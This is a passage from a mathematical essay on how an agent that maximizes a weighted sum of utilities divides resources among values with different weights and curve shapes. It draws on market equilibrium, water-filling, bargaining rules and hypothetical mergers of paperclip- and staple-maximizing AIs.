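In the discussion below Armstrong's 2018 post, a commenter proposes making one dollar worth the same to every theory. This avoids remote extremes and suits most real decisions, which are about small changes. A theory that gives money little value would get an enormous weight, because the calculation would divide by a number near zero. The commenter finds this less alarming than it sounds, since such a theory is unlikely to call for much money, and suggests using a broad basket of resources instead of dollars.

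The same commenter noticed a more serious flaw, which appears if the reference point moves with the allocation. Let V be the natural logarithm of x, so that V′(x) = 1/x. A minor value with few resources normally has a high marginal utility, which favors giving it more. But normalizing at the current allocation multiplies V by x, which makes the marginal utility 1 wherever the agent starts, so scarcity no longer helps the minor value. If the major value's marginal utility is also set to 1 each time, the agent keeps taking resources from any value with a weight below one half until that value has none. A fixed reference point prevents this, although the weight then depends on which point the parties choose.

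### Where the weights come from

Most simply, a weight is small because the parties set it that way. Two parties might give their utilities weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in their successor because those are their odds of winning a war. Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, doubts that powerful parties would accept equal weights, even though these may seem fairer. He imagines a merger between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. If both utilities run from 0 to 1 and count equally, a sizable part of the galaxy's production goes to the slug. His rule rescales each utility by what its owner would gain from controlling the other's decisions, which leaves the slug with very little influence.

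Nobody sets the weights in a mind formed by evolution, upbringing or training. Such a mind has only rates at which it will exchange one thing for another, and we need a normalization to turn those rates into weights. We can't infer its weights on any of the three scales from its spending unless we also know the shapes of its utilities. Suppose a woman gives $50 a month to strangers and spends $4,950 on herself. Strangers get 1 percent of her money, but that needn't be their weight. If she is content with this split, we can infer only that the last dollar she gives away adds as much to her weighted sum as the last dollar she keeps, since otherwise she would move it.

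In a bargain, the parties may choose the outcome first and find the weights afterward. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post argues that they generally have to, to ensure that nobody ends up worse off than without a deal. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) makes the outcome and the weights depend on each other. He accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both efficient and equitable.

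For example, suppose two parties divide 100 units, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The minor party receives x units, with utility V = 10√x and weight w. The other party receives the rest, with linear utility U = 100 − x and weight 1 − w. If "equitable" means that the weighted gains are equal, then w·10√x = (1 − w)·(100 − x). Efficiency requires that moving a small amount between the parties leave the weighted sum unchanged, so w·5/√x = 1 − w. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 2x = 100 − x, so the minor party gets a third of the stock and its weight is about 0.54. Because that weight is more than half, the label "minor" was wrong, but nobody could have known this before solving for the outcome.

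### The weights implicit in a market

In a market, the weights also follow from the outcome, which depends on who owned what at the start. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. In this equilibrium, supply meets demand and every consumer buys the best bundle she can afford. Each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to her marginal utility of income, the extra utility she would get from one more dollar.

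Suppose another dollar would bring one consumer 5 points and another consumer 1 point. A planner who counted their points equally would want to move money to the first consumer. A planner will leave the market's result alone only if she gives the first consumer a fifth of the second one's weight.

Negishi's proof works by adjusting the weights. He starts with any set of weights, finds the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum, and calculates the prices that go with it. He then compares the cost of what each consumer receives with the value of what she originally owned, plus any profits due to her. He lowers the weight of anyone who has overspent and raises the weight of anyone with money left over. He uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that some set of weights needs no further adjustment. At those weights everyone's spending matches her means, and the allocation is a market equilibrium.

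We can calculate the weights for the simplest market, in which the minor party owns 1 unit of a single good and the major party owns 99. There is nothing to trade, so each party uses what it owns.

| Utility of both parties | Marginal utility of the minor party, at 1 unit | Marginal utility of the major party, at 99 units | Minor party's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |
| 10√x | 5 | 0.503 | 0.09 |
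| x | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The minor party owns 1 percent of the good in every row, but its weight is also 1 percent only with logarithmic utility. With linear utility the weights are equal, which is consistent with the 1–99 split but doesn't determine it, because weights can't single out a point on a straight stretch of the frontier. Where marginal utility falls as wealth rises, the richer party has the larger weight. As Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper remarks, the market gives the greatest weight to the people who need goods least.

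When the stock grows, a party that owns 1 percent of it gets more, but a party with a fixed weight may not, as in the earlier comparison with an agent that always divides by four.

### A ratio that doesn't depend on the scale

Although the weight varies with the normalization, the agent's choices do not. They depend on how much the next small unit of resources would add to the weighted sum if it went to the minor value, compared with what it would add if it went to the major value:

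w·V′(x) / ((1 − w)·U′(R − x)).

Multiplying V by 1,000 also multiplies V′ by 1,000, and dividing the weight by 1,000 cancels the change. The result is the same whether we measure in trees or thousands of trees, and under all three normalizations. As long as neither utility is convex, the agent gives the next unit to the minor value when the ratio is above 1 and to the major value when it is below 1. The ratio at x = 0 therefore determines whether the minor value receives anything.

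With a stock of 10,000 units, the satiable value has a range-normalized weight of only 0.0005. Its ratio is still 0.05 × 20 / 0.95, or about 1.05, for each of its first five units, so it gets all five. If both values are instead linear and gain one point per unit, a minor value with a weight of 0.49 has a ratio of 0.96 at every division and gets nothing.

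## How does a weighted sum divide one resource?

The amount the minor value receives depends heavily on the shapes of the two utility curves. With a weight of 0.01, it may receive nothing, a hundredth of a unit regardless of the size of the stock, 1 percent of the stock, or 99 percent of the stock.

### Conditions for the best division

Moving a small extra unit to the minor value changes the weighted sum, w·V(x) + (1 − w)·U(R − x), at the rate

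w·V′(x) − (1 − w)·U′(R − x).

At the best division, one of three things must be true:

- Both values receive something, and the rate is zero: w·V′(x) = (1 − w)·U′(R − x).
- The minor value receives nothing, and its first unit would not raise the sum: w·V′(0) ≤ (1 − w)·U′(R).
- The minor value receives everything, and taking back its last unit would not raise the sum: w·V′(R) ≥ (1 − w)·U′(0).

When both curves are concave, the rate never rises as x increases, because V′(x) never rises and U′(R − x) never falls. Any division that meets one of the conditions is therefore optimal. Hooker's *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice* derives the equality for a budget shared among any number of people, some of whom turn wealth into more utility than others. The equality holds only if everyone receives something.

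Reversing the inequality for a minor value with nothing gives the entry condition:

w·V′(0) > (1 − w)·U′(R).

The minor value receives some of the resource exactly when its weight w is greater than U′(R)/(V′(0) + U′(R)). For example, if the first unit is worth 3 points to the minor value (V′(0) = 3) and the last unit of the stock is worth half a point to the major value (U′(R) = 0.5), the minor value's weight must be above 0.5/3.5, or about 14 percent.

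A small w shrinks the left side of the entry condition, but the condition can still hold if V is very steep near zero, so that the first few units matter enormously to the minor value, or if U is nearly flat near R, so that the last few units hardly matter to the major value. For example, a host who cares only slightly about a guest will still give him some dinner if the guest hasn't eaten for two days, though perhaps only a slice, because the guest's hunger fades as he eats. Once the host is full, he will give even a barely hungry guest whatever he no longer wants himself, which could be most of the meal.

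Only the slopes at these two points affect entry. Suppose the major value follows the curve 10√r for its first 25 units and then gains one point per unit. This curve is concave, and strongly so at the start. But with a stock of 100 units, the minor value's entry depends on how much the hundredth unit is worth to the major value, which is one point, the same as if the major value had gained one point per unit from the start.

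### Two linear values

Suppose each unit is worth a points to the minor value, which has weight w, and b points to the major one. Moving a unit from the major value to the minor one changes the sum by w·a − (1 − w)·b, whatever the current division or the size of the stock. If this change is negative, the minor value gets nothing, and if it is positive, the minor value gets the whole stock. It is zero only when w = b/(a + b), and then every division is equally good. With a = b, the minor value gets nothing at a weight of 0.499 and everything at 0.501.

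If a paperclip and a staple take the same resources to make, an agent that maximizes twice the number of paperclips plus the number of staples will make only paperclips, because with a fixed stock of resources each staple means one fewer paperclip. Tomasik instead expects a proportional split. He considers a paperclip maximizer that has twice as much power as a staple maximizer, represents paperclips by the vector (1, 0) and staples by (0, 1), and adds them with lengths proportional to power to get (2, 1). He takes this to mean that two thirds of resources go to paperclips and one third to staples. But (2, 1) doesn't describe how the agent would divide a fixed stock. It is the direction in which the agent would most like to move if it could add paperclips and staples freely.

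Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with three goods. A single decision-maker has $100 trillion and the utility function

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is spending on basic needs, y is spending on simulations of himself, and g is spending on a good that everyone values a little, such as flourishing new civilizations. Each good costs $1 per unit. The last two terms are linear, so they compete for the same dollars, and the widely valued good gets none. A dollar spent on simulations is worth 5 billion times as much to him, but a far narrower gap would have the same effect. If a dollar of the widely valued good were worth 0.024 points instead, it would still get nothing.

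### Two values with the same concave shape

Now let both utilities be logarithmic, V = ln x and U = ln(R − x). Their marginal utilities are 1/x and 1/(R − x), so the best division satisfies

w/x = (1 − w)/(R − x),

which gives x = wR. A minor value with a weight of 0.01 gets 1 unit out of 100, or 100 units out of 10,000. This is the proportional split that people tend to expect from a weighted sum, and it depends on both curves being logarithms with the same coefficient. Doubling the minor value's utility to 2 ln x would nearly double its share.

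Maximizing this sum is equivalent to maximizing the product x^w · (R − x)^(1 − w). *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) identifies the weighted sum of logarithms with asymmetric Nash bargaining, in which the weights are the parties' bargaining powers. Here the parties' own utilities are logarithmic, so an ordinary weighted sum of utilities produces this division. If their utilities were linear, the agent would have to take logarithms of them first to get the same division, and it would no longer be maximizing a weighted sum of utilities.

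The price of the goods that serve the minor value doesn't affect the share of the budget spent on them. If the price doubles, x dollars buy half as much, and the utility becomes ln(x/2) = ln x − ln 2. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which split is best, so the agent still spends a fraction w on the minor value. Forethought suggests that people's giving follows a similar pattern, since they rarely change how much they give when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar.

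The logarithm belongs to a family of curves whose marginal utility is r^(−γ), where r is the amount of resources and γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls. Doubling the resources divides marginal utility by 2^γ. If both values have the same γ, the best division satisfies w·x^(−γ) = (1 − w)·(R − x)^(−γ), so the ratio of the minor value's amount to the major value's is

x/(R − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/γ).

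The table shows the results for a weight of 0.001.

| γ | Utility | Minor value's share | Units out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2√r | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1 | ln r | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | −1/r | 3.1% | about 30,700 |

The shares differ so much because γ determines how far the minor value's amount must fall to offset its small weight. If the two values had equal amounts, one more unit for the minor value would add only 1/999 as much to the sum as one more for the major value. The agent therefore reduces the minor value's amount until its marginal utility is 999 times the major value's. With γ = 2, each halving of the minor value's amount relative to the major value's multiplies the ratio of marginal utilities by 4, so about five halvings are enough. With γ = 1 it takes about ten, and with γ = 0.5 about twenty.

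Hooker derives the same formula for utilities of the form c·x^p, where c is a person's productivity and p is equivalent to 1 − γ. He concludes that the division is most equal in the limit as p approaches zero, where people's wealth is proportional to their productivity. This result depends on his considering only p ≥ 0. Curves with γ above 1, where p is negative, can give a more equal division. With γ = 10, a weight of 0.001 brings the minor value about a third of the stock. Network engineers use the whole family of curves, including those with γ above 1. In *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (2018), each request for a connection has a weight, and a formula of this kind divides the capacity of the network's links among the requests.

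The share stays the same as the stock grows because, with these curves, multiplying every amount by the same factor leaves the ranking of distributions unchanged. The best division of 200 units is therefore the best division of 100 units, doubled. Moulin explains in *Cardinal Welfarism* that, among sums that apply the same increasing, continuous function to each person's amount, only those using powers or logarithms have this property.

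A constant share can still give the minor value very different levels of satisfaction, depending on γ. With γ = 0.5 and w = 0.001, the minor value gets a thousandth of the utility that the whole stock would give it. With γ = 2, utility is always below zero, and the first units raise it the most. One unit gives the minor value a utility of −1, its 30,700 units out of a million give it about −0.00003, and the whole stock would give it −0.000001. The minor value therefore has almost all the utility it could gain from resources, even though the major value has 97 percent of the stock.

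### When the first unit has only limited value

The marginal utility of every curve in that family rises without limit as resources approach zero. A minor value with such a curve therefore meets the entry condition at any positive weight, unless the major value's marginal utility for the last unit is also infinite. Other concave curves, such as V = ln(1 + x/s), have a finite slope at zero. The derivative of this curve is V′(x) = 1/(s + x), so it behaves as if the minor value already had s units from another source.

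When the major value is logarithmic, the entry condition becomes w/s > (1 − w)/R, or w > s/(R + s). Above this threshold, the minor value receives w(R + s) − s units. With s = 5 and R = 100, the threshold is about 0.048, so a weight of 0.01 gets nothing and a weight of 0.10 gets 5.5 units.

A larger stock lowers the threshold weight, because the major value's marginal utility falls as its share grows. A minor value with a weight of 0.01 receives something once the stock passes 495 units. From a stock of 10,000 it gets 95 units, close to the 100 it would get with a purely logarithmic utility. If the major value is linear, at one point per unit, the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the stock. The minor value then receives something only if w/(1 − w) > s, which for s = 5 means a weight above 5/6.

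Engineers call a version of this problem water-filling. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, divides a fixed amount of power among communication channels, where a channel that gets x units of power transmits at a rate of log(α + x). The constant α differs between channels and has the same role as s. TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling* sets a problem with 4 units of power and four channels, whose noise levels are 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5. The solution matches what happens when 4 units of water are poured into four connected vessels of equal width, with their floors at those heights. The water settles at a height of 2.5, so the channels get 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 units of power. The fourth channel gets no power until the total exceeds 7 units.

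Weights change the shape of the vessels. In our example, the major value's vessel has width 1 − w and a floor at zero, while the minor value's has width w and a floor at height s/w. With s = 5 and w = 0.01, that floor is at 500. Lowering the weight narrows the minor value's vessel and raises its floor, so the total resource must be larger before the minor value gets any, and it then gets less of each additional unit.

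### When one utility bends faster than the other

The two reasons for entry are easiest to see separately when one of the values is linear.

Suppose the minor value is logarithmic and the major value gains one point per unit. The best division satisfies w/x = 1 − w, so

x = w/(1 − w).

The amount the minor value receives doesn't depend on the total stock. With a weight of 0.01, it receives 0.0101 units whether the stock is 100 units or a billion. Its marginal utility is extremely high at first but then falls, while the major value's doesn't, so any units beyond that amount add more to the weighted sum if they go to the major value.

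Forethought's decision-maker treats his basic needs this way. He spends on them until another dollar would add no more than the 0.025 points available from simulations. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which equals 0.025 when x = 400. So he spends $400 of his $100 trillion on basic needs, and would spend the same amount if he had a thousand times as much money. Multiplying the √x term by 0.001 would cut this spending by a factor of a million, to $0.0004.

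With the shapes reversed, the minor value gains one point per unit and the major value is logarithmic. The condition becomes w = (1 − w)/(R − x), so the major value gets (1 − w)/w units and the minor value gets the rest. If the stock is no larger than (1 − w)/w, the minor value gets nothing. With a weight of 0.01, the cutoff is 99 units, so the minor value gets none of a stock of 50, one unit out of 100, and 9,901 units out of 10,000.

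A value with 1 percent of the weight can thus receive 99 percent of the resources. Lowering its weight only increases the number of units that the major value receives first. The major value gets 999 units if the minor value's weight is 0.001, and 999,999 if it is one in a million, but the minor value gets every later unit in both cases. Forethought relies on this reasoning when it predicts that the linear preferences of extremely wealthy people, if they have any, will determine most of their spending.

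Between these extremes, both values can be concave but have marginal utilities that fall at different rates. For example, if the minor value has utility 2√x and a weight of 0.001, and the major value has logarithmic utility, the major value's marginal utility falls faster.

| Stock | Minor value's share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 38% |
| 100,000,000 | 90% |

If we swap the curves and keep the weights, the minor value receives about 0.01 units out of 100, 1 unit out of a million, and 10 units out of 100 million. It gets more each time, but its share shrinks toward zero.

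When two values have marginal utilities of the form r^(−γ), the one with the lower γ gets nearly the whole stock if the stock is large enough, at any positive weight. The weight affects how large the stock must be, and the required size may exceed any stock the agent will ever control.

### Values that can be satisfied

A minor value that wants one definite thing poses a simpler problem. Suppose the thing costs c units and is worth v points, anything less is worth proportionally less, and additional resources are worth nothing. If the major value gains one point per unit, the agent makes the full purchase when

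w·v > (1 − w)·c,

and spends nothing when the inequality runs the other way. A course of treatment that costs 5 units and is worth 100 points to a minor value with a weight of 0.01 adds 1 to the sum and costs 4.95, so the agent doesn't buy it. If it were worth 1,000 points, it would add 10, and the agent would buy all of it. The answer is the same if an incomplete course is worthless. In neither case does the size of the stock matter, as long as the stock covers the cost.

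On range-normalized scales, where both utilities run from 0 to 1, the condition becomes w/(1 − w) > c/R. A weight of 0.001 is then enough to satisfy any desire that needs less than about a thousandth of the stock. Tomasik gives the survival of the human race as an example of a desire that should need relatively few resources on a cosmic scale. But if the agent's preferences stay fixed, a growing stock doesn't make a desire easier to satisfy, because the normalized weight shrinks in proportion, as in the earlier example with 10,000 units.

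With many satiable values, the agent serves them in order. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) solves this problem for parties whose utilities rise linearly up to a cap, at different costs per point. The agent satisfies the party with the cheapest points first, then the next cheapest, until the budget runs out partway through somebody's purchase. Everyone further down the list gets nothing. With unequal weights, the order depends on the weighted points that each unit brings. Suppose a stock of 100 units must serve these four values:

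| Value | Weighted points per unit | Units needed | Units received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor value A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Major value | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Minor value B | 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Minor value C | 0.1 | 40 | 0 |

Value A may have the smallest weight of the four and still come first, because it takes so few resources to satisfy. Medical triage can follow the same logic. Moulin writes in *Fair Distribution* that when the aim is to maximize the expected number of recoveries, a badly wounded soldier who needs intensive care loses out to several soldiers who can recover with few resources.

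In the same example, value B gets its 7 units only because the major value is satiable. Once the major value has all it can use, U′(R) is zero, and the entry condition holds for every positive weight, provided that the minor value has some use for resources. Forethought illustrates this with the utility function min(1, x) + k·g, where k is between 0 and 1. A single decision-maker spends one unit on the first good and everything else on the second, whether k is 0.9 or a billionth.

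This is the most favorable case for a tiny weight, but small changes to the major value can undo it. Suppose the major value gains one point per unit up to 60 units, and the stock is 100. A linear minor value with a weight of 0.001 gets the other 40 units. But if the major value continues to gain even 0.01 points per unit after the sixtieth, each of those 40 units adds 0.00999 to the sum when it goes to the major value and only 0.001 when it goes to the minor one, so the major value gets all 100. A logarithmic minor value would still receive about 0.1 units, because it rises steeply near zero. The major value might keep rising after 60 units if, for example, one more backup of whatever is already secured always added a little value.

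### Winner takes all

With convex utilities, equalizing the weighted marginal utilities minimizes the weighted sum instead of maximizing it, because each value's marginal utility rises as it gets more resources. Suppose both values have the convex curve from the earlier table, r²/100, with a stock of 100 and a weight of 0.01 on the minor value. The weighted marginal utilities are equal when the minor value has 99 units and the major value has 1, which gives a weighted sum of 0.99. Giving everything to the minor value yields 1, and giving everything to the major value yields 99.

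With two convex values, the agent therefore only needs to compare the two extremes, w·V(R) and (1 − w)·U(R). Moulin similarly observes that adding the squares of people's utilities favors transferring everything to one person, because u₁² + u₂² is less than (u₁ + u₂)² whenever both utilities are positive.

Lauzier, Lin and colleagues prove a general version in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024). It covers any number of parties with strictly convex utilities who share a stock of uncertain size. The proof assumes that nobody can end up with less than zero and that the parties can use a randomizing device such as a die. Every Pareto-optimal allocation then gives the whole stock to a single party in each possible situation. When the agent maximizes a weighted sum, the party with the highest weighted utility for the whole stock gets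 it.

Which party wins can depend on the size of the stock. In one of Lauzier and colleagues' examples, two parties with equal weights have utilities 3x² and 4x³. The first party takes everything when the stock is below 3/4, and the second takes everything when it is above 3/4. If the second party has a weight of 0.01, it gets nothing until the stock exceeds 74.25 units, after which it gets everything. So convexity can also favor a minor value if its curve rises faster than the major value's.

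A concave minor value can still get a little of the resource when the major value is convex. If the minor value is logarithmic with a weight of 0.01 and the major value follows the curve r²/100, the minor value receives about 0.005 units from a stock of 100 and only 0.00005 from a stock of 10,000. This amount shrinks because the major value's marginal utility rises with the stock, whereas it stayed fixed when the major value was linear.

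All-or-nothing utilities lead to similar contests when there isn't enough of the resource for every project. If two projects each need 60 units out of 100 and get no value from less, the agent supplies the one with the higher weighted utility. If they need 60 and 40, it can supply both, and the project that needs 40 gets all of it even with a tiny weight, as long as the other project has no use for those units.

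### The cases side by side

The next table shows how many units the minor value receives when its weight is 0.01. Unless otherwise noted, linear utilities gain one point per unit, and logarithmic utilities are plain natural logarithms.

| Minor value | Major value | What the minor value receives | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Nothing if w < 1/2, everything if w > 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
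| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | wR | 1 | 100 |
| 2√x | 2√r | A fixed share, smaller than w if w < 1/2 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| −1/x | −1/r | A fixed share, larger than w if w < 1/2 | 9.1 | 913 |
| ln(1 + x/5) | Logarithmic | w(R + 5) − 5, if positive | 0 | 95 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | w/(1 − w) | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | R − (1 − w)/w, if positive | 1 | 9,901 |
| Satiable: 5 units bring 1,000 points | Linear | 5 units if 1,000w > 5(1 − w), otherwise nothing | 5 | 5 |
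| Linear | Satiable: linear up to 60 units | R − 60 if w < 1/2 | 40 | 9,940 |
| x² | r² | Nothing if w < 1/2, everything if w > 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0.01 multiplies a different curve in each row, so the rows don't describe equally strong concerns. Comparing within a row is safer, because the agent's preferences stay the same and only the stock changes. In half of the rows, making the stock a hundred times as large multiplies the amount that goes to the minor value by at least a hundred. In four others, that amount doesn't change.

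In the remaining row, where the minor value has the curve ln(1 + x/5), the larger stock takes it from nothing to 95 units.

### Indivisible units and minimum amounts

If both values are logarithmic in the resource, the one with less weight seems guaranteed a share at any positive weight, provided that the agent can hand over arbitrarily small amounts and that small amounts are useful.

When the resource is a single indivisible unit, such as the last seat in a lifeboat, the shapes of the curves hardly matter. The agent gives the unit to whichever value has the larger weighted gain from it, and the other gets nothing. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) extends this to choosing m people out of n, using the same family of curves with marginal utility r^(−γ). Each person has a baseline utility and gains a further amount if selected. The best choice is the m people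 whose selection would raise the total most. Raising γ can change who is selected, but the other n − m people still get only their baseline utility.

With many indivisible units, a pure logarithm would help the minor value. If its weight is 0.001 and there are 100 units, its proportional share is a tenth of a unit. Since ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero, the agent would give it a whole unit rather than none. But a utility of minus infinity violates the continuity condition for expected-utility agents, because no lottery with any chance of that outcome could be as good as a sure, modest amount. So if the minor value can end up with nothing, its utility at zero must be finite.

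Suppose the minor value's utility is logarithmic, except that having nothing is as bad as having a hundredth of a unit. The first whole unit raises its utility by ln 1 − ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Giving up that unit reduces the major value's utility by ln(100/99), or about 0.01. The agent makes the transfer only if the minor value's weight, w, exceeds about 0.0022. The minor value therefore gets nothing at a weight of 0.001 but a whole unit at 0.003, which is more than three times its proportional share.

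The minor value eventually receives units as the stock grows. Wang (2020), in *The Optimal Allocation of Resources Among Heterogeneous Individuals*, shows that when each further unit benefits a recipient no more than the one before, the best allocation of discrete units follows a queue. The order in which recipients start and stop receiving units doesn't depend on how many units there are. In our example, a minor value with a weight of 0.001 is 218th in the queue for its first unit and 1,443rd for its second.

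A minimum viable amount further raises the weight a minor value needs to get any resources. Suppose the minor value is a settlement that fails with fewer than 20 units. Reaching 20 units raises its utility by 5 points, and beyond that its utility is logarithmic. The major value's utility is also logarithmic, and the stock is 100 units. Supplying the minimum lowers the major value's utility by ln(100/80), or about 0.22 points, so the agent does it only if w/(1 − w) is above 0.22/5, which requires a weight above about 0.043. A settlement with a weight of 0.04 therefore gets nothing, and one with a weight of 0.05 gets 20 units, whereas they would get 4 and 5 units if there were no minimum and their utility were simply logarithmic. With a stock of 10,000 units, supplying the same 20 units lowers the major value's utility by only 0.002 points, and a weight of about 0.0004 is enough.

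## If both values are linear, can the minor one still get a share?

Suppose 100 units are divided between the major and minor values, and each unit is worth one point to whichever value receives it. Every division totals 100 points, so the divisions form a straight line on a graph of one value's utility against the other's. This is a flat Pareto frontier, where a one-point gain for one value always reduces the other's utility by the same amount, however much each already has. As before, a weighted sum gives the minor value nothing if its weight is below one half, and at exactly one half all the divisions tie.

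Side payments can also flatten a frontier. According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, it becomes completely flat when each party has enough of a common resource, such as money, to pay the other for any change of plan.

### Winning by a hair

Armstrong's bargaining rule divides each party's utility by what that party would gain from controlling the other's decisions, then maximizes the sum. In a comment on *Gains from trade*, Dai applies the rule to Alice and Carol, who both have linear utility. Suppose Alice owns 51 units and Carol owns 49. Controlling Carol's decisions would bring Alice 49 units, so the rule divides Alice's utility by 49 and Carol's by 51. A unit therefore counts for slightly more if Alice has it, and she gets all 100. If Carol had owned 52 units, she would have received everything.

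Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Carol, the same as their shares of the property. Even with these seemingly fair weights, maximizing the weighted sum gives Carol nothing.

Another commenter noticed that the rule can make a gift unwelcome. Suppose someone offers Alice 10 more units on condition that Carol gets 14. Alice would then own 61 units and Carol 63, and Carol would take everything, so Alice should refuse.

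Armstrong accepted Dai's example and replied that the same is true of any method that maximizes a sum of utilities, because the highest sum on a straight line is almost always at one end. He expected long straight stretches to be rare in practice, since diminishing marginal utility bends the frontier. He also asked why anyone should prefer the middle of the line. An agent's utility function already includes its aversion to risk, so an agent with linear utility is just as happy with a 50% chance of getting everything as with getting half of everything.

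This is a good reply if Alice doesn't know which end of the line she will get. But suppose she owns 50 units and is equally likely to meet Carol, who now owns 51, or Dave, who owns 1. She loses 50 units if she meets Carol and gains 1 if she meets Dave, for an average loss of 24.5. Armstrong agreed that Alice would want a different bargaining rule in a case like this, and said he had been assuming maximum ignorance about whom she might meet. An agent with the minor value isn't ignorant in this way if it knows its weight and the shapes of the utilities, because it can then work out before the merger that its value will get nothing.

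### Two AIs that each need 60 percent of the universe

Dai had recommended mergers by weighted average, but *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs that could not agree to one. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or each convert half the universe.

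A successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the difference is slight. Suppose it could use both AIs' assets to make enough paperclips with probability 0.95, or enough staples with probability 0.94. It will choose paperclips, and the staple AI will have no chance of success. If the staple AI knows these probabilities in advance, it will refuse to merge, since it would have some chance even in a war. Raising the weight on staples above about 0.503 makes the successor choose staples, but then the paperclip AI will refuse to merge.

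Suppose a war would give each AI a 40 percent chance of success and would otherwise ruin both. If they instead toss a fair coin to decide the successor's goal, the paperclip AI has a 47.5 percent chance of success and the staple AI has a 47 percent chance, so both prefer the toss. Dai thinks each AI should insist on a chance close to 50 percent, which seems right if they are evenly matched. An AI with a 1 percent chance of winning a war should accept much less.

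No weighted sum can express this agreement, because an expected-utility agent never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be able to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory, and that we therefore shouldn't expect AIs to conform to it.

Neither AI's utility is linear in resources, since each utility jumps from 0 to 1 at 60 percent of the resources. The frontier is still flat, because the only efficient compromises are lotteries between the two goals.

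### Four ways to share

The parties could add a tie-breaking rule, draw lots when they merge, divide their property beforehand, or multiply their utilities instead of adding them. The table shows what a linear minor value would get from 100 units if the major value were also linear. In the lottery row, w is the minor value's chance of winning, and in the property-split row, it is the fraction of the stock that the minor value owns.

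| Method | w = 0.01 | w = 0.49 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | Undetermined | 100 |
| Weighted sum, with ties going to a 1–99 split | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Lottery | 1% chance of 100 | 49% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 51% chance of 100 |
| Property split | 1 | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| Weighted product | 1 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

### Breaking ties

A merged agent that gives both values equal weight is indifferent between all divisions of the stock, so its designers can tell it to give the minor value one unit whenever there is a tie. This violates none of the axioms, because an indifferent agent may choose any of the tied options.

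But a tiny change can undo it. If the major value's weight rises to 0.5001, or if a unit becomes worth 1.001 points to it, the agent takes away the minor value's unit. The agent also has no reason to keep to its choice, so it will move that unit later if someone offers a thousandth of a point on the major value in exchange.

The designers could instead make the agent strictly prefer the 1–99 split to other divisions with the same total. But both members are indifferent between that split and a coin toss that yields either 0–100 or 2–98. If the agent prefers the 1–99 split to the toss, it violates Pareto indifference. If it is indifferent too, it prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which violates independence.

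Tie-breaks have a more modest use in a recipe from an online discussion about merging AIs. The recipe reaches any point on a Pareto frontier, flat or curved:

- For a point where the frontier bends, build an agent that maximizes a weighted sum.
- For some points at the edge of a flat stretch, build an agent that maximizes a weighted sum and breaks ties by a second sum, such as the minor value's utility alone.
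- For the remaining points on a flat stretch, choose at random which of these agents to build.

Another participant doubted that tie-breaks were necessary, since every point on a flat face is a mixture of the face's corners. The reply was that a frontier can pass smoothly from flat to curved, with no corner in between. For example, suppose the major value gains one point from every unit, while the minor value gains one point from each of its first 20 units and gradually less from each unit after that. With equal weights, every amount from 0 to 20 units for the minor value ties. If the minor value has slightly more weight, it gets slightly more than 20 units, and if it has slightly less, it gets nothing. So no weight selects 20 units alone, but an agent with equal weights that breaks ties in favor of the minor value does.

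That agent satisfies independence but violates continuity. It prefers giving the minor value 20 units to giving it 10, but no lottery between 20 units and a slightly wasteful division is exactly as good as 10 units. Any chance of waste lowers the sum, which the agent considers first.

### Drawing lots

The parties can also draw lots before they build anything. With probability 0.01 they build an agent that maximizes the minor value, and otherwise they build one that maximizes the major value. For a linear minor value, this lottery is exactly as good as getting one unit out of 100 for certain. For a concave one it is worse. With the curve 10√x, a 1 percent chance of 100 units is worth 1 point, while a certain unit is worth 10. But Dai's AIs need something like this lottery, because each gets nothing from half of the universe.

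Whichever agent the parties build satisfies all the axioms. But the two parties, treated as a group, violate independence, because the group prefers the draw to either of its results. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem on these grounds in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B, who could receive it. It could give the good to A, or it could toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the two outcomes are equally desirable, independence requires the government to be indifferent between these policies. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives B a fair chance.

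Epstein and Segal replace independence with two weaker conditions. Suppose that two options are equally good overall, but some people prefer one and some prefer the other. Then an even toss between them must be better than either. And for any two equally good options, a toss at odds of 2 to 1 must be as good as one at odds of 1 to 2. Together with continuity and strong Pareto, these conditions imply that the government maximizes a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, one such function is

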